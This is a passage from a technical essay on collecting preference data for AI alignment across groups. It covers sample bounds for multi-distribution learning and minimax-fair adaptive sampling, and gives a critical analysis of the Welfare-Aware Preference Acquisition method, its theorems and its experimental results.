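No method can improve on the last row by more than logarithmic factors, and *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also lists this rate as tight. But the logarithms matter in practice, because two factors of log d alone would multiply 0.42 million by 69 and cancel most of the saving. With the three groups and 10 features of the running example, the saving is only a factor of 2.3 before any logarithms.

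The result also requires a randomised predictor, which draws a rule at random for each prediction. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding one fixed rule from the set can require at least on the order of dk/ε² examples, which removes the advantage over equal samples. For a deterministic predictor, Haghtalab and colleagues guarantee a worst-group error of at most twice the best possible, plus ε. This guarantee is weak when choices are noisy. If people pick the worse response 27% of the time, even a perfect rule has an error of 27%, so the guarantee allows an error of 54%, which is worse than random guessing.

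A developer usually cannot recruit annotators one comparison at a time. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that, for k groups, about √k rounds of data collection are enough to achieve a near-optimal total number of samples, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 groups, that is about 10 rounds. The paper's lower bounds suggest that using far fewer rounds would require new techniques.

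### Why each group's reward still needs its own data

These guarantees compare the learned predictor with the best single rule for all groups, which may be inaccurate for some of them. Suppose one group picks response A over B 73% of the time and another picks B over A 73% of the time. Separate rules would have an error of 27% for each group. A shared rule must predict the same winner for both, so its error is 73% for one of them, and the learned predictor is compared with that figure.

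A developer could let the rule depend on the group label. The set of rules then contains every combination of k separate rules, one for each group, and its VC dimension rises from d to kd. Replacing d with kd in the bound gives about kd/ε² comparisons, the same number needed to learn each group separately. Adaptive sampling therefore can't replace a small group's own comparisons. Shared features could reduce the number needed, whether or not the sampling is adaptive.

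The bounds for predicting choices do not carry over to choosing policies, even for a single collective policy, which seems closer to the theory because it too has to serve every group. The learner in the theory can use one example to score every rule in the set, but a comparison between two responses gives no direct information about policies that would have given a third.

### Sampling where the loss is highest

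Research on minimax fairness turned the same idea into a simple procedure. The developer estimates each group's loss under the current model, takes the next examples from the group with the highest loss, retrains and repeats. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) bounds how far the worst group's loss can exceed the best attainable. The bound is the largest estimation error in any group multiplied by a factor that grows as the smallest group's share of the ideal training mix shrinks. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2022) proves that a related method converges quickly to a minimax solution.

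Like Group Robust Preference Optimization, this procedure can favour a group whose loss is high only because its choices are unpredictable. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, split the expected squared error of a predicted probability p into two parts. If the true probability is p*, the error is

p*(1 − p*) + (p − p*)²

More data can reduce only the squared difference between p and p*. The term p*(1 − p*) comes from the randomness of the choices and never shrinks.

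Suppose group A's members are indifferent between two responses and the model correctly predicts 0.5. Its squared-error loss for group A is 0.25. Group C's members prefer one response 90% of the time, but the model predicts 0.6. Its loss for group C is 0.18, of which 0.09 comes from variation in the group's answers and 0.09 from the model's error. A developer who always samples the group with the highest loss will keep collecting comparisons from group A, where there is nothing left to learn.

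The minimax guarantee would not reveal the mistake. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has a loss of 0.25 for both groups, and no model can bring group A's loss below 0.25. The model is therefore minimax optimal, although it has learned nothing about group C.

Asking two members of a group about the same pair can measure the noise. Two independent answers differ with probability 2p*(1 − p*), so half the rate of disagreement estimates the part of the loss that data can't remove. In the example, that part is 0.25 for group A and 0.09 for group C. Subtracting it from the loss leaves 0 for group A and 0.09 for group C, which puts the groups in the right order. With 100 such pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, but that takes 200 comparisons from each group, twice as many as group C has supplied.

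Another option is to track how quickly each group's loss falls as its data grow. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (2022), by William Cai and co-authors, uses these learning curves to divide a data-collection budget. A flat curve shows that more data will not help, whether because of noise or an unsuitable model.

### Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition

Ding and colleagues consider a developer who already has an AI-predicted label for every comparison and can afford to replace some of them with human labels. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), selects the human labels expected to raise welfare most. It treats people as individuals described by profiles, not as members of groups.

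Welfare here has an unusual meaning. A person's utility measures how accurately the training labels represent that person's choices, and not how much the person likes the resulting policy. If there are M comparisons per person, the utility of person i is

U_i = 1 − (1/M) × (sum of the expected squared errors of the AI labels that remain)

The method treats human labels as having no error. It scores an allocation by summing w_i·h(U_i + c) over all people, where w_i is the person's weight, U_i is their utility and c is a positive constant. The function h(u) is u^α/α, or log u when α is 0. With equal weights, this ranks allocations in the same order as the power mean of the shifted utilities, so a lower α favours people with poor labels.

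Nobody knows the errors before buying the labels, so the method estimates them. Let p be the base model's predicted probability for a comparison, and let μ be the average prediction of several larger models, called reference models. The estimated error is

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

and the estimated gain in welfare from a human label is

w_i · [h(U_i + c + s/M) − h(U_i + c)] ≈ (s/M) · w_i · (U_i + c)^(α−1)

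In the approximation, s/M is the expected improvement in the person's labels, and the other two factors determine how much that improvement counts. With α = −5 and c = 0.5, as in the main experiments, an improvement for someone with a utility of 0.77 counts 1.8 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.90. The method picks the comparison with the largest gain, raises that person's estimated utility and repeats until the budget runs out.

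### What the theorems establish

Ding and colleagues prove that no other set of comparisons of the same size has higher estimated welfare than the set chosen step by step. This holds because each label affects only one person's utility, and a person's next label never brings a larger estimated gain than the one before. The theorem makes no assumption about the accuracy of the reference models, so its guarantee does not extend to true welfare.

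Maximising average utility can leave a stated requirement unmet. Suppose two people have utilities of 0.6 and 0.3, each has one comparison, and the developer can buy one label. Labelling a person's comparison raises their utility to 1. The average is higher if the developer labels the second person's comparison, but that choice fails a requirement that the first person's utility be 1. The first person was already better served, so the example shows a conflict with the developer's priorities, not neglect of a disadvantaged person. When groups don't overlap, maximising a suitably weighted average can always meet any set of requirements the budget allows, but the right weights depend on errors the developer doesn't know.

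When α is negative enough, the method selects the allocation with the highest minimum utility, whatever the weights. The theorem assumes that only one allocation achieves that minimum. This will rarely be true with thousands of comparisons, since swapping labels for someone well above the minimum usually leaves the minimum unchanged. The threshold for α is also extreme. With 75 people, and the best and second-best minimums near 0.85 and 0.001 apart, α would have to be below about −5,900, while the experiments used −5.

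Two further bounds are too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. One converts the welfare score into a minimum utility for the worst-represented tenth of people. With α = −5, it would guarantee that tenth only 0.58 even if everyone had a utility of 0.90. The other limits the trained model's prediction error on new people and prompts. With 75 people, 616 comparisons each and 95% confidence, its sampling term is 0.23 before including an unspecified constant, which is close to the error of 0.25 for a model that always predicts 0.5.

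### A simulation with frozen predictions

The experiments used two datasets. Roleplay contains synthetic personas, and a language model produced their preferences. OpinionQA contains real people's survey answers, and the experiments used 3,130 people with 30 questions each. The base model was Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and the reference models were Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

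Ding and colleagues simulated buying labels. They froze the predictions, selected the full 20% of comparisons in one batch, and then revealed the labels stored in the dataset. Because no answer influenced a later choice, the method selects comparisons using the models' predictions rather than people's answers, which makes it less adaptive than multi-distribution learning.

They compared WAPA with random selection and four other rules. Entropy picks the comparisons the base model is least certain about. Reference disagreement picks those where the reference models differ most. Active preference learning (APL) picks comparisons where a model trained on AI labels has a strong implied preference, and BAL-PM combines disagreement with variety among prompts. An oracle with access to every label gave an upper limit on welfare. The table shows utilities, as percentages, for the 75 North American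 personas in Roleplay. The favoured group is a random tenth of the personas, whose weight the researchers doubled, with α at −5.

| Labels bought (20% of comparisons) | Average | Lowest tenth | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| Random | 85.5 | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| APL | 82.7 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BAL-PM | 86.8 | 82.9 | 86.5 |
| Entropy | 86.8 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| Reference disagreement | 87.0 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
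| WAPA | 90.0 | 87.2 | 94.2 |
| Oracle | 96.7 | 95.2 | 99.5 |

Random selection removes about 20% of the error because it replaces 20% of the labels. WAPA removes 45%, so it is good at finding comparisons that the base model gets wrong. It outperformed the other practical rules on all three measures in all six Roleplay collections.

Much of this advantage disappears if the developer also uses the reference models to label the comparisons it doesn't buy labels for. In the four main collections, the reference models' labels alone raised average utility to about 85%, within half a point of buying 20% of labels at random and keeping the base model's labels for the rest. When the reference models labeled the rest instead, WAPA's lead over random selection fell from about 4.6 points to 1.5. Many of the comparisons that WAPA selects are ones where the base model and the reference models disagree,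 and better AI labels correct a large share of those without buying more labels. The label budget doesn't include the computation for the reference predictions, which took about 510 million tokens for Roleplay.

On the real survey answers, the base model's predictions had an average utility of only 42% to 44%. The questions had three to five options, and treating all the options as equally likely would have scored at least 60%. The 20% of labels that WAPA chose raised the model's average to between 57% and 60%, but uniform predictions with the same share of randomly chosen labels would have reached at least 68%. WAPA beat the other rules on average utility, but mostly by correcting the predictions of a model that a developer should not have used for these questions.

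The OpinionQA results also show that a welfare function that favours people with poor labels can do little for them if the models can't identify them. In the Midwest, moving from equal weights and α = 1 to the setting that favours a group and people with poor labels raised the lowest tenth from 44% to 60% for the oracle, but only from 39.8% to 40.6% for WAPA. In the other three regions, the oracle gained at least 16 points and WAPA at most about 3.

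### What remains after training

To test whether better labels produce better models, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on the Roleplay comparisons, using the dataset's labels for 20% of them and AI labels for the rest. They measured how well the model predicted the same personas' choices on new comparisons, and how well it predicted the choices of new personas. WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the difference in average predictive utility between training on AI labels alone and training on the dataset's labels alone. A model also wrote the dataset's labels in Roleplay, although the abstract calls them human.

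The difference being recovered was small, between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points. The percentage of it recovered also depends heavily on the model. The researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, where the dataset's labels made a much bigger difference. The table gives the results for new comparisons from the personas used in training.

| Model and collection | Difference between all AI labels and all dataset labels | Recovered with random 20% | Recovered with WAPA |
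|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, North America | 1.4 points | 39% | 75% |
| Qwen, Africa | 1.7 points | 43% | 86% |
| Llama, North America | 6.4 points | 23% | 28% |
| Llama, Africa | 6.1 points | 24% | 30% |

WAPA gained about 1.8 points for Llama and 1.1 to 1.4 for Qwen, but the Llama gain closed less than a third of the difference. In this table, WAPA beat random selection by 0.5 to 0.7 points for Qwen and 0.3 to 0.4 for Llama.

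The welfare settings, which distinguish the method, had almost no effect on the trained model. Across four combinations of group weight and α, no measure for the personas in training varied by more than 0.13 points. When α was 1, doubling the favoured group's weight raised the accuracy of its training labels by 9 to 10 points, but after training, the model predicted that group's choices 0.1 points worse than before in both collections tested. Each setting had a single training run, so a change this small may be chance, but there is no sign that the extra labels helped the people who supplied them. This may be because a single network learns from everyone's comparisons, so each person's labels influence the predictions for all the others.

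Improving the AI labels helped the worst-predicted people more. In a separate test, the researchers smoothed the remaining AI labels across similar personas, a method close to shrinkage. This cut the squared error of those labels by 11% to 12%. After training, utility for the lowest tenth rose by 0.25 to 0.58 points, while the average changed by less than 0.1.

Thirteen human raters also ranked the responses of four trained models, without knowing which model wrote which. On 96 selected cases, the WAPA model's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for the model trained on all the dataset's labels. The fully labelled model ranked first more often, in 38% of cases against 27%. The raters judged whether a response suited a written profile, so the test does not show whether people with those preferences would be satisfied.

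### When a coin flip is worth a label

The estimated error s can be rewritten as

s = (μ − p)² + μ(1 − μ)

Here (μ − p)² is the discrepancy between the base model and the reference models, and μ(1 − μ) is the uncertainty that remains if the reference models are right. Oddly, their sum can rank a coin flip that the base model predicts correctly above a comparison it clearly gets wrong. The score is 0.25 when p = μ = 0.5, but only 0.18 when p = 0.6 and μ = 0.9.

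Ding and colleagues point out that even in the coin-flip case, the label adds information about that comparison. This is reasonable if the aim is to complete a fixed record of one person's choices. A prediction of 0.5 may mean that the models can't predict the person's choice even though the person would give the same answer every time, in which case one label is enough to establish that answer.

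It is not reasonable if the person or group really is indifferent. A single answer then records a chance event, and training on it replaces a correct probability of 0.5 with a 0 or a 1. The table compares the score with the squared distance between the training label and the true probability, assuming the reference models are right.

| Case | True probability | Prediction | WAPA score | Squared distance before | Expected squared distance after one label |
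|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Preference underestimated | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Preference reversed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

By this measure, the gain from one human label is the discrepancy minus the uncertainty, whereas the WAPA score adds the two. The label makes the coin-flip case worse, leaves the underestimated preference no better on average and greatly improves the reversed one. The measure undervalues labels in a large dataset, because random errors in human answers tend to cancel out over many similar comparisons, while a consistent mistake in the AI labels does not. With plenty of data, the discrepancy alone is the better guide.

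The experiments give some support for dropping the uncertainty term. When the researchers ranked Roleplay comparisons by discrepancy alone, average utility changed by at most 0.07 points, even though their measure rewards labelling comparisons that people would answer at random. Ranking by uncertainty alone did 2.3 to 2.7 points worse. The full score did 0.7 to 1.0 points better for the favoured group when that group had double weight. But each Roleplay comparison has one stored answer, which the evaluation treats as certain, so the dataset can't show the harm from labelling true indifference. A developer could test for indifference by asking some people the same question twice. If their answers usually match, a prediction of 0.5 reflects what the models haven't learned rather than indifference, and the label is worth collecting.

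### Choosing whom to ask

WAPA assumes that every person in the pool will answer whatever the developer asks. In the North American collection, doubling the favoured group's weight with α = 1 assigned over a third of the comparisons to seven personas. Each received about 440, far more than the median person answered in PRISM or Community Alignment.

Other methods also choose who annotates. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, select annotators so that the labels capture a range of judgements, whereas ordinary active learning selects only the items. More recent work combines the two choices. According to Ding and colleagues, *Whom to Query for What* (2026) picks respondents and questions together, based on how much information an answer should provide and what it implies about other people's answers. They describe *Coherence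 Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) as asking poorly represented personas about uncertain items, then using the answers to keep the predicted labels consistent with one another. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback takes people as they arrive and adapts only the pair of responses it shows them.

Selecting annotators for variety makes rare views easier to find but distorts averages. Suppose 20% of a group prefers concise answers and the rest prefer detailed ones. A random sample of ten members has an 11% chance of including nobody who prefers concise answers. A developer who deliberately recruits five people with each preference avoids that risk, but the group then looks evenly divided in the unweighted data. To recover the group's average, the developer must weight each person who prefers concise answers by 0.4 and each of the others by 1.6. Those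 weights depend on the true shares, which can only be estimated from a random sample or outside data.
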